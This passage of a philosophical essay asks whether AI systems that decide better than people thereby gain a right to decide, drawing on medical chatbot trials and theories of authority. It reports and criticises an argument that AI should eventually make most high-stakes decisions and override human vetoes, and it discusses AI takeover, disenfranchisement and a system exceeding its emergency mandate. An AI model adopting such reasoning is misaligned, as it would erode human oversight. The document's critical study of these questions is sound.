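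Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who had a search engine instead, did no worse at choosing what to do and better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

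The conversations help to explain why. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly sent one to emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants often didn't use good advice when they got it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models typically offered a couple of possibilities, only about a third of which were right, and left the user to choose.

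The usual tests did not predict this. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark that draws on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the models, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a participant success rate below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results on naming conditions had no relationship to the participants' results.

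Leaving the decision to the model would not necessarily solve the problem, even if the people were the cause. The models working alone received a complete and accurate account of the case, written by three physicians. In real life that account has to come from the patient, who may not know that a stiff neck matters. Even with the full account, the models chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time.

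The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. People might take more care over their own symptoms than over a stranger's. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, but they doubt that better exam scores will automatically bring better results with real users. Testing newer systems on people with real symptoms would better show what has changed.

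*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) did roughly that and got much more encouraging results. Google researchers let 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to a chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. For 517 people who had also reported a diagnosis from a health professional, they compared the chatbot's list of possible conditions with lists that clinicians drew up from the same conversations. Other clinicians, who did not know who had produced each list, ranked the chatbot's first of three in more than half of the cases. The chatbot's lists were also significantly more likely than the clinicians' to include the reported diagnosis.

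The researchers also varied how the chatbot ran the conversation. In one group the user led, as with most consumer chatbots, and in the other four the chatbot drew out more information before it settled on an answer. Those four groups were 27.57% more accurate on average. This fits the British experiment, because a system that asks good questions should do better if patients leave things out. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test that skill. A Chinese trial suggests that users can improve too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, found that people who first watched video lessons of up to 30 seconds each understood their health needs better after using a medical chatbot than people who used the same chatbot without the lessons.

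Neither study overturns the British result, because neither had a group that did not use AI. The Google study shows that a current chatbot can suggest better diagnoses than clinicians who see only the transcripts of its conversations and cannot ask questions or examine the patients. It did not test whether patients then made better decisions.

The closest thing to a test of patient outcomes comes from a different use of AI, checking the work of clinicians. A network of clinics in Kenya tried a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), written partly by the network's staff, reports that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors over 39,849 visits, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes. A randomised trial with 9,691 patients followed. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical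 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that decisions again improved without a significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference favoured the tool but could easily have been due to chance. Failure was so rare in both groups that a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

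The evidence for A2 in medicine is therefore mixed. Some systems now do parts of a doctor's job better than some doctors under some conditions. Whether patients end up better off depends on who is using the system, how it is set up and what the alternative was, none of which an exam score measures.

### Who decides what counts as doing well

The Kenyan tool succeeded by one measure and made no clear difference by another. People who think patients' health is what ultimately matters can still value sound decisions, since a careless doctor does her job badly even if her patients happen to recover. How much weight each measure deserves depends on what we think medical care is for, which we can't settle by measurement.

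*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two Chinese hospitals of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. The 2,069 participants were patients or the relatives and carers who came with them. One of the main measures of success was consultation length, and shorter was better. The chatbot cut it by 28.7%, from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. Participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than comparable colleagues, with no increase in waiting times.

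This is a sensible goal in an overcrowded hospital. But someone who thinks a consultation is also for comforting a frightened person, or for giving her time to bring up an embarrassing symptom, could see the same 3.14 minutes as a loss. The researchers evidently had this in mind, because they also asked patients how easy it had been to communicate and how attentive the doctor had seemed. Both ratings went up. If they had gone down, the researchers would have had to decide how many minutes of a specialist's time a patient's feeling of being heard is worth, and measuring the time more accurately would not have helped them decide.

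Scores that look factual can depend on similar choices. The British experiment counted an answer as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice, so calling an ambulance for a cold and staying in bed with a brain haemorrhage both counted as wrong. Because the consequences differ, the researchers also reported the two kinds of error separately. Anyone who wants a single ranking of medical chatbots has to decide how many needless ambulances are as bad as one missed haemorrhage. A health service with too few ambulances and a man living alone might reasonably give different answers.

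Academic researchers and the companies whose products are being tested currently make most of these choices. OpenAI helped to create one coding benchmark, told the industry to replace it with another and then withdrew that advice. It published its reasons, and it deserves credit for auditing tests on which its own models scored well, but it was still helping to choose the tests on which it competes. ARC Prize sells no models, and its decision to publish results from both harnesses determined which two scores the public would argue about. Leaderboards based on users' votes give the public more of a say, though they have their own problems.

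Setting a benchmark gives people power over others in Lazar's sense. Bean and colleagues note in their review that benchmarks help determine which improvements count as useful and where research goes next. OpenAI says it uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and deployment. If the leading test of AI tutors rewarded only exam results, developers would have a strong reason to build tutors that drill children for exams. A school that bought the top-scoring tutor would then have adopted the test-maker's view of education without its teachers or parents discussing it.

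For their trial of the primary care chatbot, by contrast, Li and colleagues invited patients, carers and community health workers to help define the criteria for judging it. This took focus groups, workshops and votes for one chatbot in one country. Without a similar process, a company that cites a high score as a reason to let its system decide is relying partly on its own or another test-maker's view of what deciding well means. People who reject that view can accept that the scores are accurate and still deny that the system would decide better than they would.

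## Why better judgement may not give a right to decide

Suppose a system decides better than people in some activity, by a standard those people accept. Someone who appeals to results must still explain why this (A2) gives the system a right to decide (A3). Plato would have readily accepted this step, since he thought the few who know what is good for a city should rule it. Most political philosophers today reject it, but for different reasons. Some think no real person is wise or good enough for so much power, though one could reply that a machine might be. Others think even perfect judgement would not by itself give a right to rule.

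### From expert to boss

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, into three claims.

- Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people reached them.
- Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
- Their knowing better justifies their having authority over everyone else.

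A democrat can escape the conclusion by rejecting any of its three claims. The economist Joseph Schumpeter rejected the first, because he thought there was no such thing as the common good. Estlund objects that if no law is better than another until a vote makes it so, civil rights campaigners were deeply confused when they believed they were fighting for just laws. Socrates rejected the second claim, because he thought nobody had the necessary wisdom. Estlund accepts that claim too, because if some political opinions are mistaken, some people surely make fewer mistakes than others.

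Estlund thinks the argument goes wrong at the third claim, which commits the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he compared the fallacy to saying "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule."

Estlund admits that calling the argument a fallacy does not refute it, because an epistocrat could add the premise that whoever knows best should rule. His answer begins with an example from religion. Suppose that one religion is true, that it has clear implications for the law, and that it isn't yours. If knowing best were enough, its followers would be entitled to rule you, even though you have no idea that they are right. Their knowledge is a reason for you to accept their rule, but it seems insufficient when you honestly doubt that they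 have it.

Estlund turns this into a general requirement that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. This doesn't require everyone to agree. A man who thinks his race should rule all the others will reject any argument for equality, but his objection has no weight. A point of view can be qualified without being true, however. Most of us think that a state may not force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will. Estlund's requirement explains why, since a sane and decent person could be an atheist even if atheism is a mistake.

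Suppose a system is better than any social worker at deciding which children to take into care, and a mother doubts it. She is wrong, but if her doubt qualifies under Estlund's requirement, the system's record alone cannot justify its authority over her family. The council would need some other ground, such as a law that gives it the decision. Estlund deliberately leaves open which doubts qualify. If ignoring good evidence disqualifies a doubt, his requirement rules out much less than he supposes.

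In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that an appeal to general acceptability comes very close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund agreed, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that a majority bosses people just as a panel of expert economists would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Part of his explanation of why a majority might be legitimate, in a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, is that epistocracy involves more than some people ruling others. It also needs an "invidious comparison" to justify it, a claim that some citizens are fitter to rule than the rest.

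Estlund also gives competence a role. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could make its laws by tossing coins, since nobody would have more influence over the result than anyone else. Nobody would accept that, and Estlund infers that we expect a political procedure to have some tendency to get things right. He compares democracy to a jury trial. We accept verdicts partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth, but a verdict binds us even when it is wrong. A jailer who is convinced that the jury made a mistake still has no right to free the prisoner. Similarly, Estlund thinks that democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate method that all qualified points of view can accept. He allows that other methods may be more accurate. An AI system that outperformed every parliament would be one of them, but its laws would still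 bind nobody if reasonable people could reject its claim to make them.

### Someone else's money

Stone and Mittelstadt reach a similar conclusion. Suppose you have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would handle her money scrupulously, while she spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You would make better decisions about her finances than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to make them. They add that being good at picking the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle you to tell other shoppers where to stand. Conversely, a girl is entitled to choose her birthday dinner whether or not she chooses well.

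Stone and Mittelstadt say that other writers on automated decisions miss this point. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for example, argue that automation undermines the legitimacy of government agencies because officials often don't understand the systems they use, which weakens their claim to expertise, and because the systems make many errors, which weakens the claim to efficiency. Other critics have based similar arguments on accuracy and fairness. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that such arguments help the people they are aimed at, because if a program's errors were the only objection to its maker's power, the maker could answer it by correcting them.

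This is a good warning, but a little hard on the critics. A legislature may give an agency power on condition that it has some expertise, and an agency that loses the expertise loses part of its claim to that power. This doesn't imply that anyone with the same expertise could have taken the power for themselves. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that one of their targets, a paper by Angelina Wang and colleagues, treats accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy.

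The friend's case is persuasive partly because the money is hers, so she bears the loss. Suppose instead that she is looking after an inheritance for two young nephews and is spending it on lottery tickets. The nephews have a serious complaint, and somebody ought to stop her. That would still not make you the trustee, since a court might prefer a solicitor or an aunt, but her right to go on deciding looks much weaker. Most political decisions are more like this second case because they affect other people, and defenders of rule by the competent start from that point.

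### The case for competence

John Stuart Mill wanted to extend the vote widely, to women as well as men, but with extra votes for the better educated. In 1861 he wrote that when two people disagree about something that concerns them both, one of them, "as the wiser or better man, has a claim to superior weight", though he added that the difficulty was finding out which one. His proposal is much more moderate than Plato's. It assumes only that education tends to improve political judgement, not that there is a tiny class of sages, and Mill did not want the educated to have enough votes to run the country for their own benefit.

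A common reply is the demographic objection, which holds that educated people are unlikely to be a fair sample of the population. If they come disproportionately from rich families, for example, they may share blind spots about poverty, and giving them extra votes would magnify these. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem and that the case against the others relies on questionable empirical assumptions. The objection gives a reason to doubt that Mill's voters would decide better, so it does not apply once we have granted that an AI system decides better.

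Richard Arneson goes further than Mill. Stone and Mittelstadt group him with those who hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. They also include Joseph Raz, whose theory makes authority a service to the people under it. On such a view, democracy gets no special treatment, because a vote is a small share of power over one's neighbours and needs the same kind of justification as any other power over them.

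Even if Arneson is right, A3 does not follow directly from A2. "Any feasible alternative" includes people working without the system, officials who take its advice, a system whose decisions officials can overrule, and a rival company's system. Evidence that a program outperforms every planning officer in the country covers only the first of these. How the others would perform is an empirical question, and the answer will not always favour people. In the British medical experiment, language models given a full description of a case did better on their own than people did with the models' help.

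Jason Brennan, a well-known defender of epistocracy, tries to avoid the expert/boss fallacy. As quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he describes this as the mistake of thinking that expertise is a sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others. He argues instead from a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made by an incompetent body or made incompetently by a competent one. He compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man because it disliked his face, nobody would think he had a duty to accept the verdict. Brennan thinks an electorate that knows nothing about the issues treats the people it governs in much the same way.

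This is a better argument than the one Estlund attacked, because it starts from a complaint that the governed could make. But it supports less than an AI company would want, because reasons to take power from one party seldom determine who should have it next. We should throw out the bad jury's verdict, but the court would then swear in a new jury. It would not let a criminologist in the public gallery decide the case, even if she had followed all the evidence.

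Being outperformed also doesn't make someone incompetent. A good doctor is still good after a better one joins the practice. Standards do rise, and a surgeon who refused to wash his hands would be incompetent now, although earlier surgeons who didn't wash theirs were not. In time, a doctor who never consulted an excellent diagnostic program might be incompetent in the same way. Brennan's principle would then give patients a right to a doctor who uses the program, but it would not give the program a right to choose their treatment.

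### Handing over to better minds

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for rule by the competent, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI.

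The essay gives three reasons for handing decisions to AI systems. The systems could become far more virtuous than we are, because people can design them to be good, whereas evolution was not directed at making us good. They could also become far more intelligent. And they could act quickly enough to cope with very rapid technological change, in which some threats might develop faster than any person could respond. The author is not proposing a handover next year, and first wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, that they are better philosophers than the best humans, and that they have stable values which they would still revise for good reasons. They should also have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. Present models do not meet these conditions. The author would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but thinks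 Claude isn't yet coherent enough for the job.

The author expects that having the systems advise while people decide would work only for a while. A beginner who could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would make his play worse, and a human veto over much wiser machines would likewise make their decisions worse. More importantly, people would ignore advice they disliked. If the systems concluded that the suffering of wild animals was an enormous moral problem, most people probably wouldn't care.

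The essay then considers whether this would disenfranchise humanity. It suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. It also argues that the loss would be worth it if conscious digital minds eventually vastly outnumber us and AI rulers would treat them better than we would, because billions of beings would gain for each human who lost a say. The author also doubts that the loss matters much in itself, since we don't let children vote and wouldn't ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop.

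The cancer example is less helpful than it looks. Patients don't vote on which drugs work, but no doctor may give a drug to a competent adult who refuses it, however foolish the refusal. As Estlund notes, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Medicine is probably the clearest case in which we defer to experts about what is true but keep the right to decide.

Bentham's Bulldog's comparison with representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to other people, has the same weakness. Voters choose their representatives and can get rid of them. Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can itself produce rule by the knowledgeable without the usual objections to epistocracy. If so, people with better judgement can acceptably gain power, but by being elected. Bentham's Bulldog does want people to be able to reverse an early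 handover through a legal process.

One of the essay's suggestions avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but only by making superior judgement irrelevant. The author thinks a promising way to hand over power would be to give digital minds the vote, after which their numbers would put them in charge. Their right to rule would then rest on their being conscious, having interests of their own, and each having one vote like everybody else, so a rather stupid digital mind would have the same claim as a clever one.

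One reader who replied on Forethought's site argued that whoever controls digital minds could create millions of them to vote as instructed. The reader thought that making the systems virtuous would not help, because their owners can rewrite them in a way that nobody can rewrite a person. The author answered that systems under a corporation's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if their owners did make them virtuous, it was unclear what would be wrong with letting them make decisions. The reader replied that an owner could build virtuous systems to win the handover and then seize control. That seems right, because a system's good character protects people only while nobody can change it. The essay's safeguards, such as requiring the leading companies' models to agree, would have to hold indefinitely.

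Another reader sympathised with the essay, but pointed out that most people have almost no political power now and still have a good deal of say over their own lives. They might have more say under a benevolent machine. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates these two kinds of control. People suffer "incapacitation" if they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and humanity suffers "disenfranchisement" if it loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. A kind ruler might cause disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and the two sides disagree about whether that would be bad. One reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, whose marsh pheasant would rather walk a hundred steps for a drink than live in a cage and be treated like a king.

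### A ruler that never errs

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the wise "guardianship". His main objection, as Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, was that the job demands more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group has shown that it has them. This is a strong argument against giving such power to today's AI systems or to the companies that make them. But as Rost points out, a superintelligent system might meet the demands that Dahl thought no human could.

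Suppose a city lets a benevolent system that never makes mistakes allocate all its public housing. Dahl's objection then no longer applies, provided the city can tell that the system is like this, which is a lot to assume. One of the replies on Forethought's site (a critique that a reader had asked an AI to write) observed that philosophers don't agree on the answers to moral questions, so nobody could use those answers to check the machine's. Rost adds that if the system were much cleverer than its overseers, it might be the only one able to judge whether the measures of its success captured what people cared about. But these are limits of the people who have to pick the guardian, and we can remove them too by supposing that everyone in the city knows for certain that the system is never wrong.

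Estlund's objection is now weaker too. It can apply even to an expert who is never wrong, but only if people could still reasonably doubt that expert. Few would say that someone who disputes a calculator's long division has a view that deserves respect. If doubting the housing system became equally absurd, its claim to expertise would be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and Estlund's main reason for denying that expertise gives it authority would no longer apply. Real housing decisions are unlikely to reach that point. People who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether a family that has waited six years should come before one with a sick child, and those who disagree with the system would not be crazy or vicious just because its answer was right.

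The philosophers Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny object on grounds of equality. In Stone and Mittelstadt's account of their view, unequal power is a problem because it lets some people decide for others, which puts citizens in unequal relations, and the remedy is for each to have an equal influence over their common decisions. The objection does not depend on the quality of the decisions. If one of two flatmates makes the final decision on the rent, the furniture and the guests, the other lives under her rule even if she always chooses well.

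The objection from equality plainly applies if a company controls the housing system, because the company's managers then stand above everyone who needs a home. It is less clear that the objection applies if nobody controls the system. Every citizen then has the same influence over who gets a flat, namely none, just as they would if the city drew lots. Nobody ranks above anybody else, and people might even prefer this to pleading with an official. To revive the objection, one would have to show that people can be inferior to a thing. That is easier to believe if the system has a mind and a standing of its own, as Bentham's Bulldog expects future systems to have.

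Philip Pettit's objection looks better suited to machines, because it is about what a ruler is able to do. He holds that people are free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because he depends on the master staying kind. Rost argues that a superintelligent governor would likewise dominate people, however well it behaved, unless they could effectively contest and control what it did. A legal right to overrule it would not be enough without a practical means of doing so. When a human institution dominates people, reformers can restructure it or replace its officials, but Rost thinks there may be nothing to reform if the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs.

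Bales argues that power over people does not always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, but the team has agreed to this and benefits from it. Bales calls power over people "domination" only when it is illegitimate. He says one plausible factor in whether it is illegitimate is whether the holder could use it against those people's interests or without regard to their interests.

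On this account, much depends on whether a housing system that never makes a mistake could still treat people badly. If it could, it is in the position of the kindly master, whereas if it is incapable of doing so, its defenders can say that nobody is at anyone's mercy. Pettit would probably not be satisfied, because he also wants the public to share control equally, and a guarantee built into the machine would give them none. Others may feel that he asks too much, since a large enough group of your neighbours could also interfere with you whenever it liked, and most of us don't think this makes us unfree. In practice the difficulty hardly arises, because somebody will be able to retrain the system or switch it off, and everyone who needs a home will depend on that person's goodwill.

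So at least one objection holds even against a perfect machine if people control it, and one probably does if they don't. These objections may still not be decisive. Bentham's Bulldog would say that people's complaint about who decides is real but small, and that the benefits are enormous. But a city that knew its system to be infallible could get most of those benefits by asking for its advice. Giving the system power would add something only where people would refuse to follow the advice, and Bentham's Bulldog says as much in predicting that they would ignore the machines' views on wild animals. The case for handing over power is therefore strongest where people most object to what the ruler would do. In those cases the ruler also most needs a right to overrule them, and being correct seems least like such a right.

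### An emergency

Advice is also not enough in some emergencies. Suppose a dam is failing above a town of fifty thousand people, and only an AI system can calculate in time, from minute to minute, which roads will stay above water. Nearly everyone will live if they all follow its directions, but if people choose their own routes, the roads will jam and thousands will drown. Holding a vote would be absurd. People should follow the system's directions, and the police may close a road on its instructions, even to a driver who is sure he knows better.

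Someone who accepts the appeal to results will see this as a counterexample to everything above. Stone and Mittelstadt offer a reply through a different example. The government of apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce the law against murder, because preventing murders was important enough to justify using power it should not have had. Enforcing that law did not make the government legitimate, and its lack of legitimacy still had to be addressed. By the same reasoning, the town may be justified in enforcing the system's directions even if the system has no right to direct the town.

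That reply probably concedes too little. A driver who ignores the directions and blocks the bridge takes a foolish risk, but he also seems to disobey an instruction that he had a duty to follow. Estlund's idea about consent would explain this. Consent can be void, as when a man hands over his car keys at gunpoint. Estlund asks whether a refusal to consent might also be void, and so morally equivalent to consent. Suppose a nurse at the scene of a coach crash tells you to press a cloth to someone's wound. If it would be plainly wrong to refuse, you can hardly escape the duty by saying you never agreed to take orders from her. She has authority over you for the next ten minutes, partly because she knows what she is doing.

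If this is right, better judgement can help to create a right to decide, and it is too strong to say that expertise never gives authority. But the cases of the nurse and the dam share three other features. Everybody agrees about the aim, so no qualified point of view is opposed to it. There is no time for a fairer way of deciding. The power covers one task and ends with it, which also greatly weakens the objections from equality and domination. Public housing, sentencing, schooling and most of the other activities in which people now cite AI's test scores have none of these features.

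The Roman republic tried to limit emergency power by law. According to Rost, the Senate could appoint a dictator in an extreme emergency, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. The Romans presumably chose him because they thought he would do the job well, but his right to give orders came from the appointment, and an equally gifted general would not have had that right without being appointed.

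Rost is pessimistic about how such arrangements develop, because emergency powers tend to outlast their emergencies when the pressures on the holder to give them up weaken. A very capable system would make this worse. If it exceeded its mandate in a crisis and succeeded, people would be inclined to approve afterwards and to give it more to do next time, and each extension might be democratic. Bentham's Bulldog's argument from speed supports this concern, since it implies that technological change could require a growing number of important decisions to be made too fast for humans. The emergency would then have no end, and the townspeople's reasons for obeying the system during the flood would not apply, since they included the flood being over by morning.

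## When better results could ground authority: Joseph Raz's account

The nurse at the coach crash had authority over you partly because she knew what she was doing. Joseph Raz based his general theory of authority on much the same idea. On his view, she had authority because you would help the injured man more by following her instructions than by relying on your own judgement, and the same can be true outside emergencies. If he is right, an AI system with a good enough record, or its maker, might have a right to decide after all.

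### Authority as a service

Raz thought the main puzzle about authority was how it could ever be right to let another person's will replace your own judgement. His answer, as Owens summarises it, is that you are sometimes more likely to do what you already ought to do if you let somebody else decide. Raz called this the service conception, because it justifies authorities by how they help people act on reasons those people already have. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

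The normal justification thesis links authority to performance. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives themselves do not count among these reasons. If they did, a bully could meet the test just by getting people to obey his orders.

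Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the theory with the board of a yacht club, which bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members already have reasons to want a well-run marina. If they are likely to comply better with those reasons by following the board's rules than by each working out what a marina needs, the board meets the normal justification thesis.

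Under the dependence thesis, the board should base its directives on reasons that apply to the members independently of those directives and that bear on what the members should do in the circumstances. So it may ban slides because they get in the way of boats, but not to help the chairman's brother sell canoes. Raz allows the board to act on some other considerations, such as making the club easier to administer, provided that it acts mainly for the members' reasons.

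According to the pre-emption thesis, the ban gives members a reason to leave their slides at home, and this reason replaces some of their other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. A member who enjoys slides shouldn't weigh her enjoyment against the rule, because the board was supposed to have weighed it already. Raz compares this to a court's verdict, after which the parties may not argue the same case again. The ban replaces only the reasons the board was responsible for considering, so a member may still throw a slide to a drowning child if she needs something to throw.

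Finally, the independence condition limits this kind of authority to matters on which it is more important to act as reason requires than to decide for oneself. Questions about water slides easily meet this condition, but the question of whom to marry probably doesn't.

When people cite an AI system's scores, they compare its decisions with people's decisions, as A2 does. Raz's normal justification thesis instead compares what a particular person does when she tries to follow the system with what she would do otherwise. In the British medical experiment, people who consulted chatbots chose no better than people who used a search engine, whatever the chatbots had scored in exams. The participants were free to ignore what they read, so the experiment was not a pure test of following directives. But applying Raz's theory requires evidence about people following the system, which benchmarks seldom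 provide.

### What deferring gains

Suppose a woman who buys old boats to restore has to decide whether each of a hundred hulls is sound. An AI system that examines photographs and sonar readings judges 90% of hulls correctly, and she judges 70% correctly. Their errors are independent, so when one of them misjudges a hull, the other is no more likely to misjudge it too.

If she always defers to the system, she gets 90 hulls right. She might compromise by following her own opinion in half of the cases where they disagree. Both are right about 63 hulls (90% of 70) and both are wrong about 3. They disagree about the other 34, of which the system is right about 27 and she is right about 7. If she follows her own opinion in half of these, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she gets 17 of the 34 right. That makes 80 in all, halfway between her own score and the system's, and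 ten fewer than if she always deferred.

This is the best argument for pre-emption. People who treat an authority's view as one more consideration, and override it whenever their own arguments seem strong, lose much of the benefit of having a better judge. She should follow the system even on the ten hulls it gets wrong, because she doesn't know which ten they are.

But suppose she learns that the system is bad at wooden hulls, which make up a tenth of the boats. It is right about only 40% of those, while she is right about 70%, as usual. The system's 90 correct answers then include 4 of the 10 wooden hulls and 86 of the other 90. If she judges the wooden hulls herself and defers on the rest, she gets 7 plus 86, or 93, right. On Raz's view, the system could have authority over her about steel and fibreglass but not about wood. A shipwright who is right about 98% of hulls of every kind would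 have no reason to accept its authority.

Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most of her neighbours were. Authority of this kind is limited by person and by subject, so someone may be subject to it in one part of her job but not in another. Raz's account therefore doesn't support an AI company that claims the same authority over all of its users because of one average score.

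The boat buyer also had to find out about the wooden hulls, which she could do only because she had some skill of her own and sometimes checked. If she had deferred about every boat for ten years, she might have lost that skill, and with it her best chance of noticing where the system was weak.

### Pre-emption in belief

The buyer took an opinion about hulls from the system, so one might think she needed only a theory of whom to believe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's theory to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by trying to work it out myself. That person's belief then replaces my other reasons for and against it, as the board's ban replaced the members' reasons about slides.

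Many epistemologists accept the first half of this and reject the second. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons have too little left to recognise when an expert is talking nonsense or exploiting them. Zagzebski can answer that a believer keeps her reasons for and against trusting the expert, so evidence of his dishonesty still counts. This answer helps less when the only sign of dishonesty is that what he says seems wrong. Christoph Jäger objects that we often want to understand a subject as well as hold true beliefs about it, and that a good authority would help us understand it. For example, a student who merely copies a correct geometry proof has the right answer but does not understand why it is right.

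In the boat example, pre-emption in belief would deprive the buyer of useful information. If she ignores her own opinion, she should be 90% confident in each of the system's answers. If she takes it into account, she should be about 95% confident when she and the system agree, because it is right in 63 of those 66 cases, and only 79% confident when they disagree, because it is right in 27 of those 34. She should go with the system in both cases, so her own opinion makes no difference to what she does if she has to act at once. But if she has time, she can use the disagreements to decide which hulls to check again.

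*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this debate to machines and reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to be epistemic authorities, but argues that people should weigh the systems' answers together with whatever else they know. Users who do this keep up their own skills and are more likely to catch errors. Catching errors is important because an AI system often gives no outward sign that it is going wrong, whereas a human expert may hesitate when a question is beyond her expertise.

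In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that when a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree, another human should give a second opinion, which isn't needed when they agree. If the boat buyer followed this rule and let an equally skilled friend decide whenever she and the system disagreed, she would get about 87 hulls right. That is better than the compromise but slightly worse than always deferring to the system. The rule is still worth following if the system might be less reliable than its record suggests, or if it matters that a person takes responsibility for the result.

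Zagzebski's theory, if it works, explains why the buyer should believe what the system tells her about a hull, but not why she would have to obey if it told her not to buy.

### From being helpful to being in charge

Several of Raz's critics think his own theory has the same gap. In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma compares the case for authority with the case for taking someone's advice. On Raz's account, an authority helps you act on your reasons, but a good adviser does that too. This raises the question of why an authority may command when an adviser may only recommend.

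Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind". A large bribe might give you a reason to get yourself to believe that the earth is flat, but it is no evidence that it is. Similarly, the advantages of treating someone as an authority may be a reason to treat her as one without making her one. Darwall ties authority to accountability. Suppose you would save much more sensibly for old age if you did whatever a certain financial adviser said. If you ignored her, you would be foolish, but you wouldn't have wronged her, and she couldn't demand an explanation. A yacht club member who brings a slide into the marina, by contrast, does owe the club an explanation.

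A defender of Raz can reply that the adviser fails his test. You would probably do just as well treating her words as very good advice as treating them as binding, and perhaps you should decide for yourself how to spend your own savings. Things are different when the reasons behind a directive concern other people. Everyone ought to pay a fair share towards the hospitals, and an authority that works out each person's share helps them do so. Someone who then refuses to pay wrongs his neighbours, so he is accountable to someone.

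This reply is partly right, but it makes him accountable to the wrong party. Suppose a private firm's software calculates everyone's fair share of tax more accurately than the tax office does. If there were no official figure, you might owe it to your neighbours to pay the sum the software gives. But it still seems odd to think that the firm could demand the money or penalise you for paying late. Practical authority, as defined at the start, includes both a right to issue directives and a duty to follow them. Raz's argument may therefore establish the duty without establishing that the system, or its owner, has the right.

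In *The Role of Authority* (2011), Scott Hershovitz argues that being able to do an authority's job isn't enough to make someone an authority. He says we should look instead at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher or parent, and at what justifies giving those roles a right to command. Even if the best cook in a restaurant is a customer, the staff have no duty to obey her when she tells them how long to roast the lamb.

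Raz's defenders can answer this objection too. A kitchen works only if everybody follows the same person. Staff who took orders from the customer through the hatch would get in each other's way and wouldn't cook better, so she fails the normal justification thesis despite her talent. The chef passes partly because the others already do what he says. This answer explains why roles matter without giving up the service conception. Hershovitz could still reply that the customer would seem to be overstepping even if the whole kitchen suddenly began to obey her and dinner improved.

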